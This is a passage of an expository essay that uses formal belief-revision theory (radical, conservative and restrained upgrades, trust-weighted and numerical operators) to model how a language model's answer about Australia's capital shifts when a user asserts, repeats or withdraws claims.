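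*Distrust* is the policy of believing the opposite of what a source says. Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles feature liars who only say false things. If a liar says that he does not live on the island, you should conclude that he does. Each degree of trust has a corresponding form of distrust. The agent responds to P by performing a radical upgrade with not-P under strong distrust, and a conservative upgrade with not-P under minimal distrust.

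If the user wrongly says "It is Sydney", a model that minimally distrusts the user and a neutral model, which ignores the user, both keep the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne. The distrustful model makes no change because the best city other than Sydney is already at the top. If the user correctly says "It is Canberra", the neutral model keeps its answer, but the distrustful one moves Sydney to the top and gives the wrong answer. A model might therefore resist every false objection and still abandon correct answers when the user confirms them.

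Rodenhäuser also describes *ambivalent* attitudes, under which hearing P leaves the agent unsure whether P is true, unless it already knew. An ambivalent model would lose confidence in its answer "Canberra" whether the user said "It is Canberra" or "It is not Canberra".

### No policy can accept every claim and stay consistent

It may seem that a fully trusting agent should satisfy two requirements, which Rodenhäuser calls *success* and *sanity*. Success is the AGM postulate of the same name, applied here to every claim and every order. Sanity requires that an upgrade never remove every world from an order, because the agent would then believe contradictions.

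No policy satisfies both. For example, the claim "It is Perth" is false in every world in the three-city order.

1. By success, every top world in the new order must be a Perth world.
2. Upgrades can delete or reorder worlds but cannot add any, so the top worlds must come from the old order.
3. The old order has no Perth worlds, so the new order has no top worlds. It must therefore be empty, since any non-empty order has at least one top world.
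4. By sanity, the new order cannot be empty, which is a contradiction.

The same argument applies to any claim that is false in every world in the order. These are exactly the claims whose negation the agent irrevocably knows, so success and sanity conflict when a user denies something the model irrevocably knows.

Radical and conservative upgrade ignore an impossible claim, which gives up success, while hard update accepts it and empties the order, which gives up sanity. Rodenhäuser defines strict versions of radical and conservative upgrade that also accept the claim and empty the order, and shows that they satisfy the AGM postulates. His conditions on dynamic attitudes allow only these two responses, ignoring the claim or emptying the order, because an impossible claim must have the same effect as a contradiction. He suggests that in practice an agent would avoid an upgrade that empties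 its order. We can then read a strict policy as a restriction on what the source can tell the agent.

A language model may still reply, coherently, that the capital is Perth. This counts against the description of the model but doesn't refute the theorem. One explanation is that Perth was in the order from the start, so the model never irrevocably knew that the capital was one of the other three cities. Another is that the model only adopted the claim as a premise and never changed its ranking. A third is that the conversation added a world to the order, which the second step rules out. If the first explanation holds for every claim a user might make, the model has no irrevocable knowledge beyond logical truths.

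### Trust that depends on the claim

The policies considered so far treat all of a source's claims alike, which is often unrealistic. In one of Rodenhäuser's examples, someone might trust Tom Cruise about what it is like to be a star but not about spiritual life. Rodenhäuser represents such cases by *mixtures*, which combine two policies and a condition. The agent follows the first policy if its current order satisfies the condition, and the second otherwise.

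An agent's trust in a source may depend on the topic. Rodenhäuser represents a topic as a set of claims, so an agent can perform radical upgrades on what a mathematician says about mathematics and ignore everything else she says. A language model might likewise have strong trust in what users say about their own lives and be neutral about their claims on geography.

The condition may also concern what the hearer already believes. Rodenhäuser describes an agent who trusts his own eyes unless he believes he is drunk. In another of his mixtures, which is particularly relevant to deference, the agent performs a conservative upgrade with P unless it believes not-P, in which case it ignores the claim.

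A model with this policy and the opening order would ignore "It is Sydney", because it believes that the capital is not Sydney. If Canberra and Sydney were tied at the top of the order, it would accept the same claim and answer "Sydney". The user can settle a question that the model considers open, but cannot change an answer that the model already believes. The policy also protects wrong answers. If the model believed that the capital was Sydney, it would ignore a user who correctly said "It is Canberra".

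Some natural combinations of operators are not mixtures in Rodenhäuser's sense. Suppose a model performs a conservative upgrade with P unless it believes not-P, in which case it responds with semi-trust. If it believes the capital is Canberra and the user says "It is Sydney", Sydney ties with Canberra. The model then no longer believes that the capital is not Sydney, so if the user repeats the claim, it puts Sydney on top. This may plausibly describe giving way to an insistent user, but Rodenhäuser's definition excludes it because repeating the claim has an effect.

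### Trust as a statement in the logic

A logic of belief can also include trust without using dynamic attitudes. Liau's 2003 logic has a formula that means "agent *a* trusts agent *b* on φ", where φ is a particular sentence. As Rodenhäuser explains, if *a* trusts *b* on φ and receives φ from *b*, then *a* comes to believe φ.

The upgrades describe only what happens when the model accepts a claim. Liau's formula can express whether the model is disposed to accept a particular claim from a particular user. For example, we could state that the model trusts the user on "I live in Sydney" but not on "Sydney is the capital", and then reason about the consequences. But his setting is static, so it doesn't represent acceptance as an operation that rearranges a ranking, and it can't express the choice between radical and conservative upgrade.

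*Trust-based belief change* (Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel, 2014) extends Liau's approach with knowledge, degrees of trust and belief, and operators for announcements. In its logic, DL-BT (Dynamic Logic of graded Belief and Trust), each announcement has a named speaker. The paper presents this as an advance on earlier dynamic epistemic logics, in which announcements come from outside the system. Rodenhäuser's thesis from the same year also has named speakers. It assigns each agent a dynamic attitude towards every other agent, which determines how it reacts to that agent's claims.

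In DL-BT, each world has a number that measures how exceptional the agent considers it. The most plausible worlds have 0, and the scale ends at a maximum such as 5. Trust has a strength between 1 and the same maximum, and this strength can differ from claim to claim.

Under the *additive policy*, an agent that does not trust the speaker on P changes nothing. If it does trust the speaker, it changes the numbers in two ways:

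- it lowers the numbers of all P-worlds by the same amount, so that the best of them reach 0;
- it raises the numbers of all other worlds by the strength of its trust, up to the maximum.

Suppose Canberra has the number 0, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 4, and the user says "It is not Canberra". Sydney falls to 0 and Melbourne to 3, and Canberra rises by the strength of the model's trust in the user.

| Strength of trust | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | New order |
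|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Sydney, Canberra = Melbourne |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 4 or 5 | 3 | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra |

Weak trust gives the same order as a conservative upgrade, and strong trust the same order as a radical one. So if a model's reactions to two users look like different upgrades, it may be following one policy and trusting the users to different degrees. The result also depends on how far apart in plausibility the cities were beforehand, which a plausibility order does not record.

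Even the weakest trust makes the agent believe P, however firmly it believed the opposite. Lorini and colleagues give an example in which Bill, an investor, asks two stockbrokers whether a stock will rise. He trusts Mary with strength 3 and Jack with strength 1. If both say it will rise, Bill believes them with strength 4. But if Mary says it won't and Jack then says it will, Bill believes Jack, because Jack spoke last.

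The *compensatory policy* avoids this by balancing the sources according to how far the agent trusts them. If the agent believes not-P, it lowers the numbers of the P-worlds by the strength of its trust, but not below 0, and leaves the others unchanged, so a single claim can produce at most a tie. With the same starting numbers, the claim "It is Sydney" lowers Sydney from 1 to 0, level with Canberra, as semi-trust would. If Sydney had started at 3 and the strength of trust were 1, Sydney would fall only to 2, and the model would still believe that the capital was Canberra, though less firmly. Neither upgrade can reduce confidence in this way without changing the order of the worlds.

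When success and sanity conflict, DL-BT preserves sanity. An agent cannot trust a speaker on a claim the agent knows to be false, so announcing that claim does not change the agent's beliefs.

### Trust as a filter

A user may be credible about only part of a claim. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient's throat and tells her that she has a viral infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe him about the infection, but she has little reason to trust his opinion of the jewel.

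Hunter represents trust by dividing the possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to different cells if the hearer trusts the speaker to tell them apart. When the speaker makes a claim, the hearer first weakens it to cover every world that shares a cell with a world where the claim is true, then revises her beliefs with the weaker claim. In the example, the patient trusts the doctor to tell sickness from health but not diamonds from fakes. She therefore weakens his statement to "You have an infection" and continues to believe that her diamond is real.

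Suppose a user tells a language model, "I live in Sydney, the capital of Australia." The model trusts the user to know where they live, but not to distinguish worlds in which Australia has different capitals. The filter reduces the statement to "I live in Sydney", so the model accepts this and still believes that the capital is Canberra. Either upgrade, applied to the whole statement, would make the model believe both parts. A mixture based on topic would not separate the parts, because it classifies the whole statement as on or off topic.

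The filter determines how much of a claim the hearer accepts, but not how the rest of the ranking changes. We could therefore apply either upgrade to the weakened claim. If the hearer doesn't trust the speaker to distinguish any worlds, the weakened claim is true everywhere and the hearer's beliefs stay the same. If the hearer trusts the speaker to distinguish all of them, the filter has no effect. To rank speakers who contradict each other, Hunter replaces the cells with distances between worlds. A greater distance between two worlds means more trust in the speaker's ability to tell them apart.

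Hunter is mainly concerned with expertise, and notes that deceit would require other formal tools. Singleton and Booth write in *Who's the Expert?* (2022) that his later work with Richard Booth (2018) also assumes that the hearer knows in advance how reliable the source is. Singleton and Booth drop this assumption and infer expertise from what the sources report. But they too assume that sources are honest and make false claims only when they go beyond their expertise. Their model therefore does not cover a user who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra but says "It is Sydney" to see whether the language model will defer.

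## Can the earlier view be recovered after the model gives way?

Suppose a language model believed the user's claim P was false, and now believes P because the user said so. Recovering the earlier view could mean that the old answer is still possible, so a world where it is true remains in the model's plausibility order. It could also mean that the old belief returns when the user withdraws the claim, or that the whole old order returns, including the model's second and third choices.

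We can treat a withdrawal as an announcement of not-P, and suppose the model responds to it in the same way as it did to the claim that P. For example, the user says "It is Sydney" and later says "I was wrong, it is not Sydney".

Hard update rules out recovery in every sense, because it permanently deletes all the worlds that were at the top. Once "It is Sydney" has left only the Sydney world, a hard update with the withdrawal deletes that one too. A radical or conservative upgrade with the withdrawal changes nothing, because no remaining world fits it, so the model still answers "Sydney" after the user has abandoned the claim. Van Benthem and Smets give a similar example, "No way back", but the announcement there is true and the agent loses only a mistaken belief, whereas a false claim makes the model lose the right answer.

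Radical and conservative upgrade both keep every world, so the old answer stays possible. Both also restore the old belief when the user withdraws the claim P. Neither upgrade changes the order among the worlds outside P, so the best of these are still the worlds that were originally at the top, and the withdrawal moves them back there. This holds even if the model accepts the claim with one upgrade and the withdrawal with the other.

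An operation can keep every world and still lose the old belief. Very radical revision, for example, makes all the worlds outside P equally plausible. After the user says "It is Sydney", Canberra and Melbourne tie below Sydney. When the user withdraws the claim, those two tie at the top, so the model no longer ranks Canberra above Melbourne.

The argument for the two upgrades assumes that the model believed not-P at the start. If Canberra and Sydney were instead tied at the top, and the user said "It is Sydney" and then withdrew the claim, either upgrade would leave Canberra alone at the top. The model would then believe that it is Canberra, which it did not believe before the user spoke.

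Recovering the old belief is not always an improvement. If the model first believed that Australia's capital was Sydney, and the user correctly said "It is Canberra" but then withdrew the correction, either upgrade would return the model to its mistake. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models actually return to their first answers after a user withdraws a claim.

### Three withdrawn claims

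Whether the whole original order returns depends on both the upgrade and the claim. Each case in the table starts from the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne.

| Claim | Upgrade | After the claim | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Sydney | conservative | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
| It is Sydney | radical | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney |
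| It is Melbourne | conservative | Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney | Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney |
| It is Melbourne | radical | Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
| It is not Canberra | conservative | Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
| It is not Canberra | radical | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |

If the user names a city and then withdraws the claim, a conservative upgrade restores the model's original order only if that city started second, and a radical upgrade only if it started last. Suppose the model ranks Canberra first, Sydney second and Melbourne last, and the user says "It is Sydney". Both upgrades move Sydney to the top, because the claim picks out a single city. They differ when the user then says "It is not Sydney", which leaves two cities open. The conservative upgrade moves only Canberra, the higher-ranked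 of the two, above Sydney, so Sydney returns to second place. The radical upgrade moves both Canberra and Melbourne above Sydney, so Sydney ends up last. If the user had named and withdrawn Melbourne instead, only the radical upgrade would have restored the original order.

With more cities, the model fully returns to its original ranking less often. Suppose the model ranks ten cities without ties, and the user names one of the nine wrong ones and then withdraws it. Conservative upgrades restore the original ranking only if that city was the model's second choice, and radical upgrades only if it was the last. Otherwise, conservative upgrades leave the city higher than it started, and radical upgrades leave it lower.

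Both upgrades restore the earlier order if the user says "It is not Canberra", the objection in the original example, and then takes it back. This is generally true when the user denies exactly what the model believes and then retracts the denial.

### When the whole order returns

Let P be any claim that is true in at least one world of the order and false in at least one other.

A radical upgrade with P keeps the old order among the P-worlds and among the other worlds. The withdrawal then puts all the other worlds above the P-worlds, again keeping the order within each group. A radical upgrade with not-P alone would have produced the same result, so

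⇑P followed by ⇑¬P = ⇑¬P.

The old order therefore returns exactly when the model strongly believed not-P, since that is when a radical upgrade with not-P would have left the order unchanged. In the example, the model strongly believed that the capital was not Melbourne, but only plainly believed that it was not Sydney.

Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, proves a more general result about sequences of radical upgrades. An upgrade with P can be removed without changing the final order if a later upgrade uses not-P, even if others come between them. So if the user says "It is Sydney" and then "It is not Sydney", the order changes from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne to Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, just as it would if the user had said only "It is not Sydney".

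With conservative upgrades, the lasting change comes from the claim. A model that believes not-P would not change its order if the user simply said "not P". But if the user has first said P, the model has promoted max(P), the best P-worlds, and the withdrawal only moves the best of the other worlds above them. The final order is

max(¬P), then max(P), then all remaining worlds in their old order.

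The old order returns exactly when max(¬P) was its whole top rank and max(P) was its whole second rank. An initial belief in not-P doesn't guarantee this, because the best P-worlds may have started in the third rank or shared the second with other worlds.

Both conditions hold together only if the worlds outside P were all tied at the top of the old order. "It is not Canberra" meets this requirement because Canberra is the only world outside P and it ranked first.

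### Can the model simply undo the claim?

A user might also say "Forget I said that", which asserts nothing about the capital. Ideally, the model would then return to its old order, whatever it was, but no operation can recover that order from the new one alone.

For example, "It is Sydney" produces the order Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne from any of the following:

- Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne
- Canberra = Sydney, Melbourne
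- Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne
- Canberra, Sydney = Melbourne
- Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney

Both upgrades give this result in all five cases. Hard update loses even more information, because it reduces any ranking of the three cities to Sydney alone.

Other policies also lose information about the earlier order if hearing a claim twice has the same effect as hearing it once. Suppose that a claim changes order A into a different order B. Hearing the claim again leaves B as it is, so both A and B lead to B, and we cannot infer from B alone which of them came before. Rodenhäuser requires every dynamic attitude to treat repetition in this way, so the argument covers all of them except neutrality, which never changes the order.

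Undoing a claim therefore requires a record of the old order or of how it was produced. Liberatore discusses storing an order as a sequence of radical upgrades, starting from a state in which all worlds are tied. Every order can be stored this way, and the method is the most compact of the four common ones. For example, "It is not Melbourne" followed by "It is Canberra" gives the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne. If the user adds "It is Sydney" and then says "Forget I said that", the agent can delete the last claim from the sequence and recompute the order, which fully restores the earlier one. Adding "It is not Sydney" instead would give Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney.

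The text of a conversation can give a language model a partial record of its earlier view. It contains the answer "Canberra" and the claim that displaced it, so the model could in principle work out what it would have said without the claim. But the text seldom shows how the model ranked the other cities.

### What happens to knowledge?

Radical and conservative upgrades only reorder the worlds, so they never add or remove irrevocable knowledge. Defeasible knowledge is less secure because it depends on which worlds rank at least as high as the actual one.

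Suppose the capital is Canberra, the model ranks it first, and the user says "It is Sydney". Under either upgrade, Sydney now ranks above Canberra, the actual world. The model still defeasibly knows that the capital is not Melbourne, but it no longer knows that the capital is Canberra or that it is not Sydney. When the user withdraws the claim, Canberra returns to the top and the model defeasibly knows all three facts again. Radical upgrades restore this knowledge even though they leave Sydney and Melbourne in the wrong order.

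Only a false claim P can destroy defeasible knowledge of facts in this way. If P is true, the actual world is a P-world, and neither upgrade moves a world above it unless that world already ranked at least as high. If P is false, a conservative upgrade raises only the best P-worlds above the actual world, so the model keeps its defeasible knowledge of R exactly when it already believed R given P. A radical upgrade raises every P-world above the actual world, so the model keeps that knowledge only if R holds in all of them.

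If the model did not rank the actual world first, it may not regain its lost defeasible knowledge when the user withdraws a claim. Suppose that it wrongly ranks Sydney first, then Canberra, then Melbourne. It believes the wrong answer, but it defeasibly knows that the capital is not Melbourne. The user says "It is Melbourne" and then withdraws it. With conservative upgrades, the claim changes the order to Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra, and the withdrawal changes it to Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra. The model no longer defeasibly knows that the capital is not Melbourne, because Melbourne now ranks above Canberra, the actual capital.

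The model again believes that the capital is Sydney and not Melbourne. But Melbourne now ranks above Canberra, the actual capital, so "It is not Melbourne" is no longer defeasible knowledge. If the user then truthfully says "It is not Sydney", the model answers "Melbourne", whereas before the exchange it would have answered "Canberra".

Radical upgrades cannot cause this lasting loss. Making a claim and then withdrawing it has the same effect as the withdrawal alone, and the withdrawal of a false claim is true. A model that uses radical upgrades may lose defeasible knowledge of facts when the user makes the false claim, but it therefore regains all of that knowledge once the user withdraws the claim.

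### Correcting, forgetting and becoming dogmatic

Even if a withdrawal doesn't restore the old order, further claims might. *Iterated belief revision*, a later paper by Liberatore, compares operations by the changes a sequence of claims can produce from any starting order. An operation is *correcting* if a sequence can reverse the order of any two worlds, and *equating* if one can make any two worlds tie. It is *amnesic* if a sequence can make all worlds tie, which means forgetting everything. It is *dogmatic* if a sequence can put any chosen set of worlds at the top and tie all the others below.

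In the table, "radical revision" is not radical upgrade but the operation that makes the worlds outside P impossible.

| Operation | Correcting | Equating | Amnesic | Dogmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative upgrade | yes | no | no | no |
| Radical upgrade | yes | no | no | no |
| Restrained upgrade | yes | no | no | no |
| Very radical revision | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Radical revision | yes | yes | yes | yes |

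Neither upgrade can create a tie, so a model that starts by ranking Canberra first, Sydney second and Melbourne third can never reach the dogmatic order, in which Sydney is first and the other two cities tie below it. Very radical revision produces this order from the single claim "It is Sydney".

The upgrades can still reverse an entire order. *Iterated belief revision* proves this by announcing the ranks of the desired order one at a time, starting with the least plausible. The worlds in each rank are tied when that rank is announced, so both upgrades move the whole rank to the top.

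The same method can rebuild an order that a withdrawal failed to restore. If radical upgrades have left the model with the order Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, the user can restore the old order of Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne by saying "It is Melbourne", then "It is Sydney", then "It is Canberra". The method works exactly when the exchange has broken none of the ties in the old order. It also requires the user to know the old order and, in this example, to make two false claims.

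No sequence of upgrades can make the model forget everything, that is, bring it from a state where it ranks some worlds above others to one where all worlds are tied. *Iterated belief revision* proves this for any operation that makes the agent believe each new claim and changes nothing when the claim is true in every world. If revising by P left all worlds tied, the agent would believe only what is true in every world. Since the agent must believe P after the revision, P would have to be true in every world. The revision would then have changed nothing, so the worlds must already have been tied.

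1. The agent believes P, so P holds in all the top worlds.
2. All worlds are tied, so every world is a top world and P holds everywhere.
3. A claim that holds everywhere changes nothing, so all worlds were already tied before the revision.

An agent that had opinions beforehand therefore still has some afterwards. The theorem does not apply to radical revision, because radical revision does not always make the agent believe the claim. Suppose the model ranks Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, in that order, as candidates for Australia's capital, and treats Perth as impossible. After the user says "It is not Canberra", the model treats Canberra as impossible too. If the user then withdraws the objection by saying "It is Canberra", the model already treats that claim as impossible, so the operation ranks all four cities equally. Canberra is possible again, but the model has no opinion about which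 city is the capital and no longer even believes that it is not Perth.

*Full meet revision* promotes the best P-worlds and ties all the others. It can therefore create ties, which radical upgrade cannot do, but unlike radical upgrade it cannot reverse every order. An agent that can use both operations can get from any order to any other, except the one in which all worlds are tied.

### Returning to indecision

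The exception matters if the model was undecided before the user spoke. Suppose it considered only Canberra and Sydney, ranked them equally, and moved Sydney to the top when the user said "It is Sydney". To recover its earlier view, it would have to rank them equally again. Rodenhäuser's result about orders with two worlds shows that it cannot do this if it comes to believe every claim it is told and considers possible. Even very radical revision fails, because it creates ties only among worlds where the claim is false, and when there are two worlds, a claim the model considers possible is false in at most one.

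Hard update faces a different obstacle, because it can never reverse a change in one step. Rodenhäuser also shows that an agent cannot reach every order if all its policies have this limitation. Radical upgrades can reverse some changes in one step, such as the one that "It is Melbourne" makes to the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, but they cannot reverse the breaking of a tie.

A less trusted source can restore the tie. If a second user whom the model only semi-trusts says "It is Canberra", the model raises Canberra to the same plausibility as Sydney and is undecided again.

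## What happens when the user insists or makes several claims?

Hard update, radical upgrade and conservative upgrade give the same answer after a single claim that the model considers possible, but they leave different rankings of the possibilities below the top. Further claims can bring those lower-ranked possibilities to the top, so the three operations can produce different answers in a longer conversation.

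A single upgrade also cannot always replace a series of upgrades. Suppose a model ranks Canberra first, Sydney second and Melbourne last, and performs a radical upgrade on everything the user says. If the user says "It is Melbourne", the ranking becomes Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney. If the user then says "It is not Canberra", it becomes Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra, the reverse of the original. No single radical upgrade could reverse the ranking, because any claim puts at least two of the three cities in the same group, and those two keep their order. A single conservative upgrade could not reverse it either. Smets's *Learning by Questions and Answers* gives an example with the same structure and contrasts it with hard updates, which can always be combined into one.

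### Three claims about a cat

Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, describes a man, Bruno, whose cat escapes from its cage at a railway station. Bruno searches the streets and hears meowing from under a pickup truck. Then a caller tells him that the cat is in one of the station rooms, lured there by a can of tuna.

Bruno tells a language model that the cat is outside the station, then that he heard meowing, and finally that the cat is not outside after all. The model should end up believing that the cat is not outside and that Bruno heard meowing.

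The model initially ranks the four possible worlds as equally plausible. In the table, O and I mean that the cat is outside or inside the station, and M and S mean that Bruno hears meowing or silence. An equals sign marks a tie.

| After the claim | Conservative upgrade | Radical upgrade | Restrained upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is outside | OM = OS, IM = IS | OM = OS, IM = IS | OM = OS, IM = IS |
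| I heard meowing | OM, OS, IM = IS | OM, IM, OS, IS | OM, OS, IM, IS |
| The cat is not outside | IM = IS, OM, OS | IM, IS, OM, OS | IM, OM, OS, IS |

With conservative upgrades, the model ends up with no belief either way about the meowing. The second claim promoted only OM, the most plausible world with meowing in it, and left the two inside worlds tied. The third claim then moved both to the top. Radical and restrained upgrades had already ranked IM above IS, so under those policies the model still believes that Bruno heard meowing.

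Each conservative upgrade made the smallest change that would get the model to believe the latest claim. After all three, the model no longer believed a claim that Bruno had never retracted or contradicted. The order of the claims also matters. If Bruno had mentioned the meowing first, when all four worlds were still tied, a conservative upgrade would have promoted both worlds with meowing, and the model would have kept that belief.

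But forgetting the second claim is sometimes right. In Liberatore's other version of the story, Bruno doesn't hear anything, but he sees something under the pickup truck that moves like a cat. He believes his cat is out there, so he concludes that there is a cat under the truck. When he learns that his cat is in the station, he loses his reason for thinking so, because what he saw could have been something else. Conservative upgrade correctly drops the belief that there is a cat under the truck, while radical and restrained upgrades wrongly keep it.

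Both stories have the form "x, then y, then not x", so no operation that receives only these three claims can handle both correctly. Liberatore attributes the problem to conservative upgrade always accepting a claim under current conditions only. It treats "I heard meowing" as "If the cat is outside, I heard meowing". He therefore extends revision to conditional claims and defines an *uncontingent* revision, which accepts a claim in every situation that meets its stated condition. This gives the right result in both stories if the meowing claim is entered without a condition and the claim about the cat under the truck is entered with the condition that Bruno's cat is outside.

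Users seldom state such conditions. "I heard meowing" and "There is a cat under the truck" are both plain assertions, and a language model would have to infer that only the second depends on what Bruno believed about his own cat.

### Restrained upgrade

Richard Booth and Thomas Meyer introduced restrained upgrade, the tie-breaking variant of conservative upgrade, in 2006 under the name "restrained revision". In the notation used for the other upgrades, x ≽′ y exactly when

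- x is in max(P), or
- neither x nor y is in max(P), and either x was strictly more plausible than y, or the two were tied and it is not the case that y is in P while x is outside it.

This preserved Bruno's report of meowing because IM and IS were tied when he made it. Without ties to break, restrained and conservative upgrade are the same operation.

In an example from Smets, in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, Professor Albert Winestein feels that he is a genius, and knows that this is because he is a genius, drunk, or both. He ranks these possibilities without ties, with sober genius as the most plausible, drunk non-genius next, and drunk genius last. In fact he is a drunk genius. His friend Mary Curry tells him that he is drunk, and a conservative upgrade makes him believe that he is drunk and not a genius. If she then tells him that he is a genius, he goes back to believing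 that he is sober.

Both of Mary's statements are true, but the second cancelled the first. A restrained upgrade would have the same effect. With radical upgrades, Albert would believe both statements and so reach the truth.

### What should survive the next claim?

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision. They correspond to the earlier conditions on the order but can also be stated in terms of beliefs. Let A be the first claim and B the second.

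1. If B implies A, then hearing A and then B leads to the same beliefs as hearing B alone.
2. If B contradicts A, then hearing A and then B again leads to the same beliefs as hearing B alone.
3. If hearing B alone would make the agent believe A, then so does hearing A and then B.
4. If hearing B alone would not make the agent believe not-A, then neither does hearing A and then B.

For example, a user who says "It is not Canberra" and then "It is Sydney" should leave the model with the same beliefs as a user who says only "It is Sydney". Under the second postulate, a user who says "It is Melbourne" and then "It is Sydney" should also leave the model with those beliefs.

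Radical, conservative and restrained upgrade all satisfy the four postulates, so the postulates don't rule out the model losing its belief in the meowing. Let A be "I heard meowing" and B "The cat is not outside". In the model's state after Bruno's first message, B alone would leave it with no opinion about the meowing. The fourth postulate therefore rules out the model believing, after A and then B, that there was no meowing, but it allows the model to have no opinion.

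The *independence postulate* closes this gap. Booth and Meyer proposed it, as did Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher. It has the same condition as the fourth postulate but a stronger conclusion:

- If hearing B alone would not make the agent believe not-A, then hearing A and then B makes it believe A.

Conservative upgrade violates independence in the meowing story, whereas radical and restrained upgrade always satisfy it. Albert's case does not count as a violation, because "You are a genius" on its own would make him believe he is sober. To preserve Mary's first statement, we need a stronger condition, which Abhaya Nayak and colleagues call *recalcitrance*. It requires that an agent who hears A and then B still believes A if the two are compatible. Radical upgrade satisfies this for any claims that are jointly possible, but restrained upgrade does not.

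If we treat "There is a cat under the truck" as an unconditional claim, Independence is too strong for the story of the truck, because it requires Bruno to keep a belief he no longer has reason to hold. Independence is reasonable only when the second claim has support of its own.

The same contrast appears if the final claim is hard information. Rodenhäuser's chapter on robustness begins with a puzzle in iterated revision, then studies which attitudes survive when hard information arrives. If, after Bruno's second message, the model learns for certain that the cat is inside, it loses the plain belief in the meowing that conservative upgrade produced, but it would have kept the firmer beliefs that the other two upgrades produce.

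### Saying the same thing again

Suppose the user makes one claim and repeats it. Hard update and the radical, conservative and restrained upgrades are all *idempotent* for factual claims, which means that applying one of them twice in a row with the same claim has the same effect as applying it once.

So none of them can describe a model that says "Canberra" after the user's first and second "It is Sydney" but gives way at the third. If the model considers Sydney possible, they all make it give way at the first claim. The weaker forms of trust can't describe this model either. With semi-trust, the first "It is Sydney" produces a tie between Canberra and Sydney, and the tie remains however often the user repeats the claim.

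Smets argues from the Success postulate that repetition is useless, because an agent that has learned a fact already believes it. This argument is enough if we record only whether the agent believes the claim, but repetition might still make the belief firmer, since an agent that believes P may still have room to move other P-worlds up. Rodenhäuser requires idempotence for another reason, that a policy without it might not reach its fixed point in one step.

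Dropping idempotence does not by itself explain how a model can resist a claim at first and yield when the user repeats it. Suppose the model's reaction depends only on its plausibility order and the claim. If the first "It is Sydney" leaves the order unchanged, then so must the second and the hundredth, because the model is in the same state each time. A model that holds out and then yields must therefore have changed before it yielded. Perhaps its order shifted below the top, its state includes something that the order leaves out, or the later messages contained information that the first did not.

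### Giving way gradually

*Improvement operators*, which Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez introduced in 2008, take the first of these routes. They replace Success with a weaker requirement, that the agent comes to believe a claim after hearing it often enough. One version raises the P-worlds one step at a time. A P-world that was tied with a world outside P moves above it, one immediately below becomes tied with it, and one further down stays below.

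Suppose the model starts with the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, and the user keeps saying "It is Melbourne".

| Times the user has said it | Order |
|---|---|
| 0 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
| 1 | Canberra, Sydney = Melbourne |
| 2 | Canberra = Melbourne, Sydney |
| 3 | Melbourne, Canberra, Sydney |

The model accepts the user's answer the third time the user states it. If the user had proposed Sydney, the model would have been undecided after one claim and accepted it after the second, because Sydney started higher in its ranking. The number of claims needed depends on where the proposed answer started in that ranking.

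Numerical ranks allow a delay even when the order has no intermediate steps. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) analyses several operators that Hans van Ditmarsch proposed in 2005. As in DL-BT, the most plausible worlds have the number 0. The mildest operator adds 1 to each world's number if the claim is false there, then lowers all the numbers equally so that the lowest is 0 again.

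Suppose Canberra has the number 0, Sydney 2 and Melbourne 4, and the user keeps saying "It is Sydney".

| Times the user has said it | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Canberra |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Canberra |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | undecided |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Sydney |

The first claim doesn't change the order of the cities, but it halves the distance between Canberra and Sydney. An observer who could see only the order would think the model had ignored the user.

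Camargo proves that this operator violates Success and so is not a revision in the AGM sense, but considers it a useful description of how an agent responds to mild evidence. For AGM revision, the paper recommends a numerical version of radical upgrade, which adds enough to the numbers of the worlds outside P to rank them all below the P-worlds. With the same starting numbers, this operator makes the model answer "Sydney" immediately, and Canberra's number becomes 1. Each repetition then raises Canberra's number by another 1, so the order stays the same while the model's belief in Sydney gets stronger. But under the same operator, a single "It is Canberra" would restore the old answer, however many times the user had repeated the claim about Sydney. The model would need more claims to change back only if those claims were handled by a milder operator, such as the one that adds 1.

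Measuring belief with numbers does not guarantee that repeating a claim strengthens belief in it. In Wolfgang Spohn's original theory of ranks, each piece of information comes with a degree of firmness, and the agent ends up believing it to exactly that degree, so hearing it again with the same firmness changes nothing. The rule can even weaken a belief. One of van Ditmarsch's operators amounts to Spohn's rule with the firmness always set to 1. In Camargo's example, an agent believes p and assigns the number 2 to the only world where p is false. When the agent hears that p is true, this number falls to 1, so the agent believes p less firmly. A language model that worked this way would become less sure of "Canberra" when the user agreed with it. Repetitions add up only if each claim shifts the numbers by a fixed amount, as van Ditmarsch's mildest operator does, rather than setting them to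 a fixed level.

The effect of repeated claims also accumulates under the compensatory policy of Lorini and colleagues. If Sydney starts at 3 and the model's trust in the user has strength 1, three repetitions make Sydney as plausible as Canberra.

These rules can describe a model that yields under pressure, but they treat one user repeating a claim three times the same as three users making it independently. If three people have each looked up the capital, their agreement is much better evidence than one person's word, whereas someone who looked it up once adds hardly any evidence by repeating the answer.

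### What insistence says about the user

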